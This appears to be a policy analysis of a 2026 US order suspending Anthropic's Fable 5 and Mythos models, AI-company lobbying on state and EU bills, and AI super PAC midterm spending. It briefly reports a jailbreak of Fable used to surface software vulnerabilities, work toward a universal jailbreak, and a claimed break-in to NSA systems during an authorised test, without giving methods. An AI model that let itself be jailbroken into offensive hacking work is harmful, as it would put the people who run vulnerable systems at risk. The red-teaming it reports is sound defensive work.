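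Accounts differ on whether Amazon or the administration made the first approach. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else, and that officials sent him on to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico account in which a source said that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Amazon has not confirmed any conversation. If the administration did ask, it was already worried and the demonstration only gave it something to act on.

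The government acted within about a day. By an official's account, the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that in a 1 p.m. call the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", but no details about the threat. Amodei joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

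The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", a word that appears in the headline of Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

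Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The technique in the report had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and had a lot to lose, so its word alone would not settle the matter.

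**Why everyone lost access.** US export rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export, even inside the country, so the order covered foreign customers, foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. A nationality check at login would still have left gaps, because many businesses had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee could reach the models through an internal tool.

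The order angered allies. A British MP complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable, and French politicians called for AI that Washington could not shut off (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Reuters reported that the order puzzled experts who favour export controls on advanced models, and quoted Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who said it "was not well thought-out".

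### What outside experts made of it

Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They argued that the jailbreak had only produced work that defenders do every day, and that several other models could do the same work, including a Chinese model that is free to download. If they are right, the order prevented very little harm and took a useful tool away from the people who fix software.

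Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and signed the letter, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, and many of the signatories work for companies that may use such models, so they are not disinterested. But they had the right expertise, and they agreed on a technical point that anyone with access to the other models could check.

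The government's worry had further support from Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK's AI Security Institute. He had written on June 9 that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, which would open up a broad range of hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) could not establish whether this influenced the order. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, though it expected that someone eventually would.

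This narrows the disagreement. The experts judged what Amazon's technique had extracted from Fable, and concluded that other models offered the same. Officials worried about what else the underlying model could do if someone got further. Both could be right, because a minor jailbreak might be harmless or might be a first step toward a serious one. Finding out would have required more testing, and a 90-minute deadline left no time for that.

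In late June the administration allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in most cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government more early access and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. According to the AZB, the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

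If officials adopt that severity scale, they will have a better way to judge the next report than they had in June, but they will also rely on the companies' own view of what counts as serious.

### Ignorance, security or politics?

Officials' limited technical understanding may explain only part of the order. One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. The Decoder took this as a sign of the government's ignorance, because people who work with these models know that all of them can be jailbroken. Anthropic had said so when it released Fable. If officials applied the same standard to every company, no frontier model could stay on the market.

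The shutdown is weaker evidence of officials' ignorance than it looks. Hours before the letter, they had asked Anthropic to take both models down completely, and the export order had almost the same effect. Officials may have understood that a nationality rule would force a general shutdown, and used it because it was the quickest legal power they had.

Officials may also have known things that the experts did not. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency told him, the day before the order, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No agency has confirmed this, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* repeats it from The Economist. If it is true, the shutdown is much easier to defend despite the thin evidence about Fable, because officials already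 had strong evidence about its underlying model.

An administration official also gave Axios a technical reason for singling out Anthropic. The official said that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House soon afterwards asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. This looks more like a policy based on models' capabilities than a vendetta against Anthropic.

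The case for a political motive rests mostly on how officials talked. "They screwed us," one told Axios. Another Axios source suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to make everyone feel "safe, secure and happy". Officials also faulted Anthropic for enlisting a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness about security. The evidence against a political motive is that the White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, which it called completely unrelated, and that it dropped the controls in under three weeks.

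The explanations also overlap, because officials' limited technical understanding made their political relationship with Anthropic matter more than it had to. Amodei told them, correctly if the outside experts are right, that the jailbreak was narrow. They had no quick way to check, so they had to decide whether to believe him, and after a year of quarrels they did not. With better technical understanding, they could have distrusted Anthropic and still discovered that it was right about this jailbreak. The order may also have made officials' lack of understanding worse. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies could now be less open with the government about their models.

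The government's files from June 11 and 12 would be the best evidence. If government testers reproduced the jailbreak, compared Fable with GPT-5.5 and found that Fable gave an attacker real extra help, then officials acted on security grounds and the outside experts were missing something. If nobody ran the comparison, officials did not know whether Fable gave attackers extra help, even if they had other fears. If the comparison showed no difference and officials issued the order anyway, that would point to politics or to some other secret worry about Mythos. The files might also record whether anyone asked how Anthropic would check nationality, which would show whether officials foresaw the general shutdown.

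Outsiders can learn something from how the government treats the next company. GPT-5.6 is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI got a request before release, while Anthropic got an order after it. A fairer test would be how officials respond to a jailbreak report about an equally capable model from a company on good terms with the White House. In June, officials accepted a fix that was far from perfect, a new Anthropic classifier that stops one jailbreak technique most of the time. Either they learned during those 18 days that perfect resistance was impossible, or they had never really required it.

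## How does lobbying by AI companies change bills?

Officials who write AI bills usually have more time than the officials who shut down Fable in a day, but they depend on companies in much the same way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek out people with expertise. The large technology companies that supply this expertise have a stake in the rules. Most of this happens in private, but outsiders can see how much companies spend, whom ministers meet, and how a bill's wording changes between drafts.

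### How companies reach officials

AI companies usually influence bills through information subsidies, in which they send a legislator's staff an analysis of a bill, often with replacement wording for the next draft. Some of this help is good, but staff without a technical background will struggle to separate it from points that serve the company. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) remembered a hearing where experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company.

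A company with access to ministers can make its case before a bill exists. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) reports that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to discuss the country's AI policy. *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025), a highly critical account by The Citizens, reports that Kyle had invited Hassabis to "sense check" the policy and, as far as The Citizens knew, had asked nobody in civil society to do the same.

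Companies also threaten to leave or to withhold products. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. A threat to withhold a product is fairly credible, since a company that does not sell in a market avoids most of that market's rules. A threat to move offices is weaker if the law covers everyone who sells in the state, wherever they are based.

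When companies hire former officials, they gain people who know how a law was written and whom to call. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The prospect of such a job could also make officials more lenient with companies while they are still in government, but that is much harder to observe than the hiring.

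AI companies also pay for research at universities and think tanks. Academics who study large models often need a company's computers, so they may choose questions that interest the company. Funding can also have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because a company can find researchers who already agree with it and give them money, a post on an advisory board and a larger audience.

### What observers say about influence

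To find out which of these channels matter most, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks.

The interviewers showed each person a table of ways in which industry can influence policy, and asked which were most relevant to AI.

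| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Companies use several tactics to set the agenda. They tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or steer attention toward chatbots and away from military and police uses of AI. They also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for a law. One interviewee complained that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. This advantage complicates the case for teaching officials more about AI, because an official who learns about it mainly from companies may also come to see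 it as they do.

Most of the interviewees who discussed outcomes worried that lobbying would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hurt competitors, which is the usual account of regulatory capture (when an industry's influence makes rules serve it instead of the public). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

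The table shows how often interviewees mentioned each channel, which is a poor guide to how much effect the channel had. Fifteen people might notice companies talking about China, even if a single private meeting decided what a clause said. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so their interviewees were people who watch lobbying or are lobbied themselves. They found interviewees partly through their own contacts, and the list they showed them may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place too early to cover a few topics well. Interviewees had little to say about how companies influence enforcement, because nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, the UK or the EU.

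Most interviewees did not think US policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it has while the debate continues. The researchers define capture as requiring both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which results were harmful.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is much less cautious. It catalogues 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms and describes governments as complicit. Two of the most common justifications for these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. The catalogue is useful for finding cases, but a lobbyist who calls a rule red tape may be right, so the argument alone isn't enough to show capture.

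### How much companies spend

American lobbying disclosures give a better idea of scale. The figures below are for federal lobbying, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | about 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | about 9.4 |
| Anthropic | under 3.5 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | about 2.2 |

The 2025 totals for Meta and Alphabet come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. OpenAI's comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which summarises Issue One's work. The 2026 column sums first-quarter figures from Fortune (2026) and second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic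 spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its 2025 total must be below $3.5 million.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both company records. Anthropic had spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

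These sums are tiny for companies of this size, but they pay for many lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies (the four in the table plus Microsoft and Nvidia) in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. A senator's office has a handful of people to cover all technical subjects.

The disclosures give limited information about lobbying on AI bills. They do not divide spending by issue, so Meta's total, for example, includes its lobbying on children's online safety. They also leave out grants to think tanks and lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most of the AI laws. A company must list the bills it lobbied on, but it does not have to say whether it supported or opposed a particular clause, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes.

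AI companies disagree about regulation, so their combined lobbying budgets don't measure the strength of one side. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) points out that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the watchdog group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, the biggest spender of the newer AI companies, has supported several safety bills and wants stricter limits on chip exports, which Nvidia has opposed.

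### Whom British ministers meet

The UK publishes lists of ministers' meetings, but not lobbying budgets. Democracy for Sale's *"Shocking" scale of Big Tech's influence over Labour* counted 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft in the second half of 2024. It found an average of six meetings a week when it included senior civil servants and the rest of the technology industry.

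Democracy for Sale investigates corporate influence and clearly thinks there is too much of it. Its figures count meetings with technology companies on any subject, so they don't show how often AI regulation came up. A department whose job includes attracting investment would also meet many companies even if it ignored their views on regulation. Baroness Jones, a government minister, told the House of Lords that the claim that the government only ever listened to big technology companies was "as unfair as it is unfounded".

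Ministers who meet one side more often can still get a distorted picture of opinion. If companies say in eight meetings that a testing requirement would be expensive, and an academic says in one that it would be cheap, the minister may reasonably take the companies' view to be the consensus. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

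### California's two bills

Drafts of bills provide more direct evidence, and California has an unusually good set. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
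|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Show that a model lacks hazardous abilities, or take strict precautions, before training it | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Check on compliance | Developer's yearly certificate, under penalty of perjury | Yearly outside audit; no perjury clause | No audit |
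| Public body | New Frontier Model Division | Board in an existing agency | Incident reports to the emergency services office |
| Penalties | Attorney general could act before any harm | Fines mainly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

Several of the changes in the middle column came from Anthropic, which wrote to legislators in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It wanted the state to drop the new division and to punish companies whose carelessness led to a disaster, instead of enforcing detailed precautions in advance. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed the division, the perjury clause and most fines for conduct that had not yet harmed anyone. Wiener announced that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and named Anthropic, though he said the company had not got everything it asked for.

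This is very clear evidence of influence, since the bill's own author described it. It is less clear that the changes hurt the public. Courts know how to apply a standard of reasonable care because negligence law has long used one, whereas nobody knew how to prove before training that a model would be harmless. The threat of a perjury charge might have kept honest engineers from making such a prediction. Removing fines for violations that had not yet caused harm was a more serious loss, because a company that skipped its safety tests would usually pay nothing if no harm followed.

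Safety groups also lobbied. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, was one of the bill's co-sponsors. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that help write a bill and argue for it. So lobbying shaped the first draft as well as the amendments. The campaigners had no product to sell, but they had a strong view about how dangerous AI is, which other experts disputed.

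The amendments mostly satisfied Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI warned in a letter that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and argued that Congress should deal with risks from frontier AI. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to any company doing business in the state.

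Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Industry critics had made this second argument for months, urging legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of models.

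SB 1047's focus on the largest models probably doesn't fully explain why Newsom vetoed it. He later signed SB 53, which keeps the same computing threshold and concentrates even more on the biggest developers by adding a revenue test for the heaviest duties. Either he cared less about the size of the models than about how heavy the duties were, or something changed his mind in the year between the two decisions. The expert group he set up after the veto may have changed it. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53.

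Legislators also weakened the second bill, SB 53, before passing it. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. It got much less, because SB 53 only lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports, and companies that sign the EU code are not exempt from anything. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

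### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act in 2025 with SB 1047's failure in mind. They left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and new agency from the start. An early version required yearly outside audits, but legislators dropped the audits before both chambers passed the bill in June.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can agree to sign it if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. The threat of a veto gives the governor leverage in these talks, which are private, so outsiders cannot see who asked for what. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Hochul throughout, while a super PAC with money from AI investors announced that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's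 text with California's, according to reports at the time. She signed the bill in December 2025 after a compromise, and the amendments became law in 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; publish and follow a safety framework |
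| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Adds an office in the financial services department |

The biggest change was the removal of the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Under the June text, the state could have argued in court that a model was too risky to release, regardless of the company's own policy. The final law requires a company to follow its framework, but the company writes that framework itself. In the decision formula, this lowers r, the share of the harm that the rule would prevent.

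Hochul said that the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This aim is sensible because writing two different safety documents for the same model costs a company more without making anyone safer. It explains the new revenue test and much of the new wording, but not everything she accepted. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, although California allows 15 days for most incidents, and created an office that California does not have. Hochul seems to have given up some uniformity when legislators pushed back, so it was probably one of her reasons rather than a fixed limit.

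OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and asked Congress for a national law. They may have welcomed it because it was the bill they lobbied for, or because they preferred two similar state laws to two conflicting ones once it was clear that New York would pass something.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated uses, so a company that sold a hiring tool had duties, but the developer of the model inside it mostly did not. As these models spread, EU governments and the European Parliament considered how to include them. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials the year before not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United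 States, where many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Parliament's text of June 2023 did not treat these systems as high-risk in themselves, but it placed duties on the developers of all "foundation models", the large models that others build products on. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and register their models. By October, negotiators were moving toward a compromise with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

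In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha, a similar company in Germany, had both lobbied against the rules. Cédric O had served in the French government and had direct access to it.

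The three governments got part of what they wanted. The deal of December 2023 kept binding rules and fines. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, although developers of open-source models are excused from some of the documentation. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties on testing and incidents, which depend on the computing threshold. The deal also kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to widen the open-source exemption and to raise the threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

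After the deal, President Macron still complained that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". This argument could have come from lobbyists, but Macron wanted a French AI industry and would have had reason to make it even if Mistral had never lobbied him. The argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft a few weeks after governments approved the text. Members of the European Parliament complained that the case for a European champion had helped an American company.

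In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and education. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

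The final version came into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delays the first group of high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force. The companies therefore got much of what they had requested on high-risk duties, but their request on general-purpose models was refused.

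The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to use these standards to show that they complied, and without them would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant. The standards were in fact late, and a regulator might have moved the date even without lobbying. But industry experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write the standards, and one of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees suggested that some companies could be delaying that work on purpose. If so, the delay in the standards was partly a result of lobbying. One interviewee's suspicion is weak evidence, though, and standards for complicated products are often late even when nobody delays them on purpose.

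### Why a match is not proof

In all three places, companies asked for weaker duties and the duties became weaker. This does not prove that lobbying caused the change, because a change can have several causes, and some would have produced it anyway. Legislators also remove audits because auditors are scarce, the state budget is tight, or a wavering colleague wants a simpler bill.

An invented example gives a sense of how misleading a match can be. Suppose that legislators drop an audit clause from 60% of AI bills when companies do not oppose it, and from 80% when they do. Someone who studies only the bills that companies opposed will find that the request matched the outcome four times out of five. Yet lobbying accounts for only a quarter of those deletions:

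(0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

Nobody knows how much lobbying by AI companies changes bills. Large companies lobby on nearly every serious AI bill, so researchers have almost no bills without lobbying for comparison.

Companies also tend to ask for changes they think they can get, and they ask for many at once, so some requests will match a bill's final text by chance. An official may already have been planning a change and be glad to let a company take the blame or credit for it.

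Comparing drafts of a bill can understate companies' influence as easily as overstate it. If legislators leave audits out of a bill because they expect a fight, companies have shaped the bill without lobbying, and the drafts won't show it. The RAISE Act's sponsors left out parts of SB 1047 before anyone had lobbied on the new text. They may have been avoiding a second veto, or may have decided that those parts were bad ideas.

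The strongest evidence here is Wiener's own statement about Anthropic's amendments, because he had little reason to exaggerate a company's role in his bill. It is better evidence than a match between a company's request and a bill's text. Refused requests also show that officials did more than copy what companies sent them. OpenAI did not get its European shortcut into SB 53, and European companies did not get their pause for general-purpose models. There is little public evidence about lobbying on the RAISE Act. Comparing Hochul's correspondence with companies to the successive drafts might show whether a lobbyist sent her office particular wording before it appeared in her proposal. Even if the wording were identical, she might already have wanted the change and used the lobbyist's text because it was available.

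## Do elections push officials toward restriction or away from it?

Voters can remove elected officials from office, whereas lobbyists can only make their work easier or harder. In the 2026 US midterm elections, investors and AI executives spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favoured light regulation, while polls found that most voters distrusted AI and wanted it to slow down. A rival group of donors, including Anthropic, spent at least as much on candidates who wanted stricter rules.

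### Why defeat one legislator?

Most of this money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024.

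Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, who lost the Democratic Senate primary in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It spent another $40 million helping to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. Defeating a critic removes a vote and warns other legislators that they could be next. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for tougher AI rules, told the newspaper that members of both parties were scared of a repeat.

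The threat can work even if the group rarely carries it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill has a 5% chance of becoming the next target, and that an attack would lower their chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is

0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point

If few voters notice the bill, sponsoring it might gain the legislator only half a point. The super PAC can then deter a legislator who cares mainly about re-election just by threatening to spend, without spending anything on that race. If voters care enough for the bill to be worth two points, the same threat will not deter that legislator.

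Advertisements from AI super PACs often don't mention AI. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In a Democratic primary in New York, it attacked Alex Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency. The advertisements are meant to sway voters, who care about prices and immigration and mostly dislike AI, but they also serve as a warning to legislators, who know who paid for them and why.

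Fairshake's record also shows that a frightening reputation guarantees little. The Clarity Act, a bill the crypto industry badly wanted, failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 on September 15, 2026, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. By then the industry had spent over $200 million on the 2026 elections. In November, Brown won a Senate seat again.

### The two networks and their money

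Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. It had received about $125.8 million by October 29, 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). Nearly all of it came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), their firm Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million), and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($12.5 million each).

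Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched a few months later to oppose it. Public First's non-profit arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, 2026). Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections, while Dario Amodei himself gave the network $1 million. The restriction may make little difference, because Anthropic's money can cover the group's other work and free up other donors' money for elections.

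News reports give very different totals for this spending, mostly because they count different things. The writer Molly White, who tracks the money in *Tech Influence Watch*, warns readers not to add together donations, committee funds and election spending, since these are the same dollars at different stages.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | Campaign Legal Center |
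| $125.8 million | Money received by Leading the Future | Truthdig |
| $63 million | Public First's midterm spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Both sides' super PAC spending on House and Senate races | Stan |

The last figure is the best measure of what both sides spent to elect or defeat federal candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes it from White's tracker. It is very close to the $78.5 million that CNBC calculated from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. CNBC attributed about $34 million to Leading the Future and $39 million to groups that want stronger safeguards. UA.News does not explain the remaining $5.5 million.

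The higher figures from NDTV Profit (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, probably include spending that the FEC does not count as support for a federal candidate. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, for example, and a linked group spent over $5 million on advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas that praised data centres without endorsing a candidate. Public First gave $3 million to another committee, which supported Scott Wiener in California.

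Even $54 million leaves much of Leading the Future's money unexplained. Stan reports that it ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so about $105 million had left its accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

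None of these totals covers state races fully. Meta alone announced $65 million for two super PACs that work on state elections.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, although HR NEWS (2026) reports $13.2 million. On June 23 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state assembly, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

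The $8 million spent against Bores could have changed the result, since he lost by only four points. But Lasher also had the support of Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. According to HR NEWS, many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

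The result did little to change policy in Leading the Future's favor, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Its value to the group depended on how other legislators interpreted it. Nervous ones would have noticed that Bores wrote an AI law and lost, while the more confident would have seen that he came second in a crowded field, with allies providing twice as much money as his opponents spent attacking him.

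Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

In the days after the election, NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including the Mississippi Senate race, where ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed the candidates separated by dozens of votes.

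Two state legislators who had worked on major AI laws won House seats with Public First's help, so that work did not keep them out of Congress. Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI Act and made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. Rutinel's win in Colorado's 8th district is better evidence than Wiener's of how general election voters react to such a record, because a Republican had narrowly won that seat in 2024.

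Leading the Future's preferred candidate lost the competitive general election on which it spent the most. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $500,000 each on two other Republicans who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana.

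### Why win rates don't measure influence

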